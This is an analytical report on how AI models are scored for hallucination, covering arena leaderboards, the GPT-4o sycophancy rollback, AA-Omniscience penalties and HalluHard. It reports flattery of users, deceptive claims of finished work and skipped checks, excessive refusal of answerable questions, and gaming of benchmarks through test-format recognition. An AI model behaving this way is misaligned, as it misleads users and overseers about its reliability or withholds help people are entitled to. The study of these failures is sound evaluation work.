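In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether users value an admission of doubt. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of the engine's mistakes. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

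The same phrase therefore made the system more useful and less trusted. This gives some support to the commercial case against abstention, but participants used the engine only for the experiment, so the results don't show whether they would have stopped using it. The engine also still gave an answer when it expressed doubt, whereas someone who receives only "I don't know" has nothing to check and may react more strongly.

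In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Participants rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, even though those responses left them more convinced they were right and less inclined to make amends. The conversations concerned judgement and advice, where falsehood is harder to define than in a question about a date, but the results suggest that users' willingness to return is a poor test of whether an answer served them well.

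### Choosing the version that voters like

A developer can take advantage of voters' preferences without further training by testing several versions of a model and releasing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some developers had tested many versions privately on the arena and published only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

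A developer who picks the best of several scores benefits partly from luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who keeps only the higher score still benefits from it. With intervals of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

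This advantage fades as new votes arrive. Arena estimates that it is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and falls to zero with more data. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Neither Arena's estimate nor the simulation measures how much Meta or Google actually gained.

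The other advantage comes from real differences between versions, so more votes do not remove it. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well on internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, although their intervals also overlap slightly. Arena considers it good that testing helps developers identify their best models, though "best" here means most popular with voters. If voters miss false claims, the winning version could be one that makes more of them, and fresh votes would confirm its lead. Singh and colleagues did not check the versions for accuracy.

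In one experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the arena, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not measure human votes.

Arena also disputes the charge of favouritism. It says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test privately if there is capacity. Singh and colleagues, however, saw no academic laboratory doing so. After the criticism, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

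#### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the arena, which puzzled users because the model they could download seemed worse than some ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a different version "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, LMArena said the entry had been customised for human preference, and it changed its policy as a result. The arena version was among the models that fell in the rankings when LMArena controlled for tone and style.

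Developers, then, can and do tune a model to win votes. Neither the ranking nor the style correction could show whether this version also made more false statements than the public one.

#### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o case involved a different kind of vote, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a new reward based on these ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

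OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI's account concerns ratings inside ChatGPT, so the case is not evidence that the public leaderboard caused the problem, although a GPT-4o update from the previous month had taken second place on the arena. It does show that a leading developer added users' approval to a model's reward and got a more agreeable model, and that users' approval in a trial did not reveal the problem.

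### Comparing votes with facts

Arena has since begun to check the claims that voters may miss. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, giving accuracy a weight of 25%. It had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles in its text arena and 40,000 in its search arena. A claim counts as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. It should be almost impossible for a model to top this ranking if it makes many false claims, or if it avoids them by being unhelpful.

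According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), however, the new ranking is an optional setting, so visitors see the order based on votes unless they look for the new one. The labels could also be used to measure directly how often voters reward falsehood, by calculating the share of votes that go to the response with a false claim in battles where the other response has none.

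In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index for agents, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. It counts failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks that were never done. A user who sees only a tidy final report could easily approve of it without knowing that the agent skipped the checks it describes.

One comparison from 2026 goes against the idea that votes generally favour models that guess. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but an Omniscience hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Despite guessing more, GPT-5.5 ranked only seventh on 27 April in Arena's vote-based text ranking, where Claude Opus models held the top places.

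This is a single snapshot of models that differ in many other ways, and Omniscience consists of expert-level questions that may be rare among visitors' prompts. Voters may also have liked Claude's writing better. Still, although the experiments give good evidence of a preference for confident style, that preference evidently does not always put the model that bluffs most at the top.

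## What happened when leaderboards began to penalise wrong answers

In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues released their preprint, Artificial Analysis launched a public ranking that deducts points for wrong answers. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), makes much the same case against accuracy scoring as the preprint. The ranking now has a year of results.

### How AA-Omniscience works

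*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from academic and industry sources, then reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

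Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. They are instructed to say so if they don't know the answer, because that is better than getting it wrong. The instruction doesn't specify how many points they lose for an error, so the rubric is only partly open.

At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The index has an error penalty of 1: it is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero.

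Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get right. On 24 April 2026, its *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 as answering 57% of questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 86% and an index of 20. The model did not get the other 43% of questions right, and it answered 86% of those incorrectly, which is about 37% of the test. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives the index of 20.

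The same arithmetic gives the shares for Claude Opus 4.7, which had an index of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%. If r is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, then r − 0.36(100 − r) = 26, so r is about 46.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

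GPT-5.5 ranked first of all models on accuracy but third on the index.

A low hallucination rate means little on its own. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, at 1%, but it is a very small model and must have declined nearly every question it did not know the answer to. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates at its launch, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so its index was about −6.

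### From 5 to 54 in a year

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score has risen steeply since then.

| Date | Leading model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Soon after launch | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
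| 1 November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The last score comes from a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, leaving 3,000. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, most models score lower on the new version, so 54 probably understates the gain, though Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old version in September and 46 on the new one in November.

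Other changes affected the scores. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 53% in November 2025 and 56% the following April. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher Intelligence Index scores because of more robust grading. Differences of a few points between dates therefore mean little, but these changes are far too small to explain a rise from 5 to 54.

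The November results show how much the choice of score affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its index of 46 means it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. An accuracy leaderboard would put Fable first, even though it gave more than four times as many false answers as Gemini.

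Carbon's score of 54 is low mainly because it left so many questions unanswered. Of the questions it answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got about 93% right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless presents the score as evidence that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. Its headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but by 1 November Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous model. Argon was not among the top three on the index, so it can have got at most about 48% of the questions right.

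### More knowledge or more abstention

A model can raise its index by knowing more or by guessing less. Calculating the index with the new accuracy but the old hallucination rate separates the two effects. GPT-5, for example, was right on 39% of the questions at launch and had a hallucination rate of 81%, for an index of about −10. With GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% and the same hallucination rate, the index would have been 57 − 0.81 × 43, or about 22, so greater accuracy accounts for about 33 points. GPT-5.5's actual hallucination rate was 86%, which lowered the index by 2 points.

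The table applies this method to models from three developers. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro (53% right, with a hallucination rate of 88%) come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 (43% right, with a hallucination rate of 58%) come from VentureBeat. The results may be off by about a point because the published figures are rounded.

| Change of model | Index | Effect of higher accuracy | Effect of the change in hallucination rate |
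|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | −10 → 20 | +33 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 5 → 10 | +10 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 10 → 26 | +4 | +12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | 13 → 54 | +9 | +32 |

OpenAI's gain came entirely from greater knowledge. Anthropic's came from greater knowledge at first and then mostly from fewer guesses. Google's came mostly from fewer guesses, although that comparison spans the change of version. Harder questions lower Carbon's accuracy, so the 9 points probably understate the difference in knowledge. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge because a cautious model declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

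Much of Google's improvement came before the new version of the test. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 on the original test, 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro scored at its release. The newer model's accuracy was no higher than the 56% that Artificial Analysis then listed for Gemini 3 Pro, so at least three-quarters of the gain came from guessing less.

### The weight in the Intelligence Index

Developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination ranking, as the slow uptake of earlier ones suggests. AA-Omniscience has more influence because it is also part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Decoder reports that version 4.0 of that index replaced three older tests, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, with AA-Omniscience and two others. The index gives separate weights to accuracy and to 100% minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the net score. VentureBeat reported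 the weights for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published those for version 4.1.

| Version of the Intelligence Index | Weight of accuracy | Weight of the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 10% | 5% |

The Intelligence Index originally gave accuracy and caution equal weight, but accuracy now counts twice as much. Caution's 5% weight can still decide first place. Cutting the hallucination rate by 20 percentage points adds 1 point to a model's score, and Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 1 point, 59 to 58.

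GPT-5.5's April results illustrate the incentive. Under the version 5.0 weights, its 57% accuracy would earn 5.7 points and its 86% hallucination rate another 0.7, for a total of 6.4. Suppose OpenAI made it decline a further 20% of the questions, of which it would have got a quarter right. It would then be right on 52% and wrong on 22%, and would earn about 7.9 points. The extra caution adds 1.5 points, but it may reduce scores elsewhere. A drop of 5 percentage points in accuracy on both HLE-Diamond and CritPt, which together make up 20% of the index, would remove 1 point, leaving a third of the gain.

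Scoring the hallucination rate separately also gives points to a model that knows nothing. A program that declined every question would earn the full 5 points for its hallucination rate, only 1.4 fewer than GPT-5.5 would earn from both parts. Its net score would be zero, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5.

### Whether the penalty changed the models

Scores rose after Artificial Analysis began to penalise errors, but we can't be sure the new ranking caused the rise, because there is no control group of developers who worked without it. Models and training methods changed over the same period, and Kalai and colleagues' preprint had drawn attention to guessing before the ranking existed. A company might also reduce hallucination because its customers complain.

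Some of the improvement in accuracy would have happened without the penalty. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models know more, though they do not consistently hallucinate less. Accuracy leaderboards already reward knowledge, so only the fall in guessing could be evidence that the penalty worked.

How Jackson and colleagues chose the questions may also have exaggerated the early rise. They tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. Questions that 2025 models happened to fail are therefore likely to be over-represented, which would lower scores at launch and make later models look better by comparison.

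Developers facing the same public penalty also moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 scored above zero at launch, when no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate cannot have been much above 64%. GPT-5.5's rate was 86% five months later. (The Decoder gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 81%, but Jackson and colleagues report that figure for GPT-5, and a rate that high would have given GPT-5.1 a score well below zero.) After the ranking appeared, then, OpenAI released a model that guessed more, and that model took first place on accuracy.

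xAI went the other way. Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64% at launch. By April, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model, 17%. It was not in the top three on the index, so its accuracy was at most about 32%. xAI had released a newer model that scored lower on accuracy and guessed far less, which is what one would hope to see if the penalty worked. But a difference in size could also explain the lower accuracy, and there is no evidence of why xAI made the change.

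The ranking has made caution easier to advertise. Before it existed, developers had few prominent scores that showed the benefit of a model declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's first place on AA-Omniscience gave Google favourable coverage, and Tom's Hardware suggests that a low hallucination score could be a significant selling point with governments and companies.

### Models that are told the penalty

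A penalty could also work without retraining if models adjusted their answers when told about it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They told the models that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100. A control prompt allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no penalty.

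On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses across all the models and prompts. The models were wrong between 6% and 36% of the time. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, even a model that is wrong on 6% of questions loses an average of 0.56 points per question, whereas it would lose nothing by abstaining on all of them.

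The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They got 85% to 96% of these right, so answering everything was sensible at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but hardly any of them became more cautious.

Some models did abstain more under a penalty on GPQA, where the questions were much harder for them. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of the questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 20.8% when an error would lose 100 points. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These figures are evidence against Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that leading models are "penalty-blind". Models seem more willing to abstain when the subject is visibly difficult, but they still abstain far too rarely.

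The four newer models in the *Nature* experiment responded to stated penalties, but without the two-answer fix they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A model that uses the rule to maximise its score should never score below zero. These models either misjudged their chances of being right or did not act on accurate estimates.

Mohamadi and colleagues quote a case that looks like the second kind of failure. DeepSeek-V3 was asked to work out the combined salaries of two people four years after a known date, with a penalty of 5 for an error. It wrote that the problem did not give one person's pay rise and that "I don't know" was the safest answer, but then answered 99,076.92. This is wrong according to the test's answer key, but it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, which is one reasonable reading of the question.

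Faulty answer keys become a serious problem when penalties are large. If the key is wrong on one question in a hundred and each wrong answer loses 100 points, a model that answers every question correctly would earn 99 points and lose 100, scoring below a program that answered nothing.

Training a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has not worked well so far. Mohamadi and colleagues' model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, and they note that another group's model, trained with stated thresholds, did not adapt to them at all. For now, a developer that wants a particular level of caution has to build it into the model.

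### Who decides what an error costs

Any fixed penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can change the ranking. With a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 26 to 20 in April. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use 0.5, which would have put GPT-5.5 ahead by 38.5 to about 36. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.66, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does less harm than that.

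This objection is weaker than it sounds, because scoring by accuracy also sets a penalty, of zero. Few people who rely on a chatbot for facts would say that a false answer does them no harm. Testers can also publish the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions so that readers can apply their own penalty, such as 9 for a hospital or 0.1 for a novelist. On the November results, Gemini 4 Carbon's score would have stayed above zero up to a penalty of about 12, while Claude Fable 5.1's would have fallen below zero at just over 3.

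Artificial Analysis has another answer for what it calls decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Its Decision Index averages a model's score over every possible threshold. The calculation uses the version of the rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing:

1. A model that gives its preferred option a probability p should answer at every threshold below p and abstain at every threshold above it.
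2. The thresholds at which it answers contribute p if the option is right and nothing if it is wrong.
3. The thresholds at which it abstains contribute the average of t over the range from p to 1, weighted by the width of that range, which comes to (1 − p²)/2.
4. The sum, multiplied by 100, is the score for the question.

A model that gives its answer a probability of 80% scores 98 if it is right and 18 if it is wrong. At 50%, it scores 87.5 or 37.5. This is the formula Damani and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence honestly, rescaled to 0–100. The tester no longer has to choose one threshold, but giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice, and a hospital would want to weight the high ones more. The method also needs a probability for each answer, which ordinary chatbots do not supply.

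A related objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how much an error matters. AA-Omniscience tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, so its results may overstate how cautious a model is when a user gives no such instruction. Instructions like this can have a large effect. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when told that only right answers counted. A company that builds a product on a model can add a similar instruction for all its users, so the test is a better guide to how cautious the company could make its product than to how cautious the model will be with a casual user.

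### Too much caution, partial answers and new ways to cheat

A penalty can also make models decline questions they could have answered. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on both answerable questions and ones with no supported answer, such as questions about invented people or institutions. The table shows how often four of the models abstained on each kind of question.

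| Model | Abstained on questions with no supported answer | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94% | 4% |

Qwen3-8B would have ranked first on a test with only unanswerable questions, although it refused more than a third of the questions it should have tried. Qwen3.5-9B and the Mistral model show that a model can be cautious without refusing so many of the questions it should try.

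On AA-Omniscience, a model gives up a point when it declines a question it could have answered correctly, so the net score discourages excessive caution. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. However, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and refusing them all, which scores zero, would now leave a model far behind the leaders. A smaller penalty would make refusing everything less competitive, but it would also reward guessing more often.

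Partly right answers are harder to score fairly. AA-Omniscience gives them zero, the same as an abstention, and does not count them as errors. An answer of "25" when the correct figure is 24.8 therefore avoids the penalty for an outright mistake. But a model can also lower its hallucination rate by rounding numbers or otherwise giving less detail, because a vague answer may count as partly right where a precise one would be wrong.

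The grader's instructions allow hedged guesses. In one example, the model is asked which philosopher first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. It says it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the response counts as an abstention because the model said it did not know. A user would probably find this response more helpful than a bare "I don't know", and the rule lets a model give it without risking a penalty, though it earns no credit.

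Developers can also target a ranking that penalises wrong answers. To limit this, Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should score better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis found that public scores were on average 0.2 points lower across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 was launched. It has also made more of the Intelligence Index private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that private material made up 40% of the index's weight, twice as much as in version 4.1. The tests it marks as private in version 5.0 add up to 60%.

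Private questions protect against memorised answers, but not against a model trained to recognise the test's format. A developer could train a model to be cautious whenever it sees a short factual question with an instruction like the one in AA-Omniscience. The model would then do equally well on the public and private questions while guessing as freely as before in ordinary conversation. Meng and colleagues found that such habits could form easily. They trained a simple program to recognise unanswerable questions using only words and word fragments. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question from a set it had not seen, the program rated the unanswerable one as more likely to be unanswerable about 98% of the time. Many of the unanswerable questions could be identified by words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival". A model could learn to abstain when it sees those words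 without getting any better at judging what it knows.

### Which other rankings have followed

Most changes to scoring have been partial, and two of the four below come from Artificial Analysis itself:

- **Decision Index.** Besides averaging over thresholds, it includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.
- **Harvey LAB-AA.** This test has agents produce legal documents. Since version 1.1, a document that meets every marking criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit, which removes the reward for filling a gap with an invented fact.
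- **Arena.** Its optional factuality ranking, described earlier, counts false claims against a model.
- **Know2Guess.** Meng and colleagues give a point for abstaining when a question has no supported answer. On the answerable questions, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, as they do under binary scoring.

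## Whether gains on benchmarks show up in use

The best score on AA-Omniscience rose from 5 to 54 in a year, but that test consists of short, expert-level questions that models answer from memory. Chatbot users ask questions that weren't chosen for their difficulty, and they usually get longer answers, often based on a web search. The higher score therefore doesn't show whether they now read fewer false statements. Developers, academics, journalists and fact-checkers have tried to measure how often chatbots get things wrong, and their results range from about 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from what they count. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, the error rate is 10% for testers who count claims and 100% for those who count answers.

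### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested four models with web browsing on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI tested the same models on SimpleQA without web access. The table shows those results beside the ChatGPT figures, which come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

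| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | ChatGPT prompts: false claims | ChatGPT prompts: answers with a major error | ChatGPT prompts: right claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The o3 model's accuracy on SimpleQA was 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, yet about 13% of each model's claims on the ChatGPT prompts were false, and slightly more of o3's answers contained a major error. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking, was only one point more accurate on SimpleQA but cut the share of false claims by 65% and the share of answers with a major error by 78%. Predictions of what ChatGPT's users would see based on SimpleQA accuracy would have been wrong both times. Predictions based on the SimpleQA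 error rate would have been little better, since it fell by 6 points at each step.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to search the web more effectively, which a test without web access can't measure. But gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 when both models had browsing switched off and OpenAI asked them for biographies and for detailed answers about particular objects and concepts.

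OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them, a behaviour that SimpleQA accuracy does not measure. When testers asked about an image they had removed, the model gave a deceptive response 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. When its browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% and 61%. But it still recognised only 53% of the cases in AbstentionBench that called for abstention, up from 44% for o3.

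The last column of the table allows a rough estimate of how many right claims were lost as false ones were reduced. An average o3 answer contained about 8.8 claims, of which 1.1 were false. An average gpt-5-thinking answer contained about 7.5, of which 0.3 were false. That is 0.5 fewer right claims per answer and 0.8 fewer false ones, which is a good trade. The faster gpt-5-main did less well against GPT-4o. Its answers contained 0.9 fewer right claims on average and only about 0.4 fewer false ones, so they are better only for a reader who thinks a false claim does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, or who regards some of the lost claims as padding.

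Outsiders can't check any of these figures, because the conversations, the answers and the grader's verdicts are private. When people independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Even so, the 25% disagreement rate is about twice the highest share of false claims in the table (12.9%), so the exact levels are uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader marked them all, provided it didn't miss more of one model's mistakes than another's.

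The figures also don't show how often a model abstained. A reply of "I don't know" adds no claims to the total and counts as an answer without a major error. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model improved because it knew more, searched better or declined more often.

OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare with these. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card gives new results for gpt-5-thinking alongside those for its successors.

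| Model and source | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, gpt-5-thinking's share of false claims fell by three-quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. A change in the model is unlikely to have caused both, but a change in measurement could have, for instance if the new grader split answers into more claims and the new prompts were harder. Readers therefore can't combine the two series to work out how much ChatGPT has improved since GPT-4o.

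Within the newer series, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than gpt-5-thinking, the model it replaced. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 improved by roughly 30 to 40%, which is about right compared with GPT-5.1. Compared with gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5.2's share of false claims was 27% lower and its share of answers with a major error was 21% lower.

### What developers claim for newer models

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) attributes the company's claims about the model to internal tests. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI said the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also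 said it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

A relative reduction means little without the starting rate. A 52.5% reduction could take a model from 20% false claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%, and the difference would matter to a hospital.

A test set built from flagged conversations also tends to make the next model look better than it is. Suppose a model makes mistakes at random in 10% of conversations, and users flag every one. If the company runs the same model again on the flagged conversations, it will make mistakes in only 10% of them, so errors will appear to have fallen by 90% even though the model hasn't changed. Real errors recur more often than this, and a company can reduce the bias by running both the old and new models afresh, but some bias is likely to remain.

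Other published figures for recent models come from benchmarks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of AA-Omniscience correctly. It also had the lowest error rate, 12.1%, on questions in 12 languages about facts that Wikipedia covered in only one language when the questions were collected. These are good results on hard questions, but the tests are no more like a customer's conversation than the leaderboards are.

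Google's FACTS benchmark does at least include a part in which models can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | From memory | With web search | Grounding | Describing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

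Without search, 46 percentage points separate the first model from the last. With search, the gap is under 11. A leaderboard of answers from memory may therefore exaggerate how much the finished products differ, since most of what one model knows and another doesn't is a search away. (The order stays the same, with Google's own model first on Google's own test.)

An accuracy score doesn't show how often a model is wrong, because the questions it didn't get right may include some it declined to answer. Hacks/Hackers counts all of those questions as errors when it concludes from Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. The difference between declining and being wrong matters more for Claude Opus 4.5, which left a third of SimpleQA unanswered in the *Nature* experiment.

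### HalluHard: long answers with sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that resembles professional work more closely. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One asks whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so the tested model answers three times. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

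To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in law, research and medicine and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 per subject. Their judging system looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and fails a claim if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, it checks 600 whole answers per model and fails any that include an invented package, import or function.

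| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
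| gpt-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

Published error rates for gpt-5-thinking include 1.1% and 4.5% on ChatGPT-like prompts, 40% on SimpleQA and 64.8% on HalluHard.

HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so Claude's rate of 60% does not mean that three in five of its statements were untrue. A model without search has to cite sources from memory, which is difficult even when it has the fact right. The questions are also meant to be hard. For example, half of those on research come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The average mixes claims in three subjects with whole answers in the fourth, so it isn't a share of either claims or answers, though it works well enough for comparing models.

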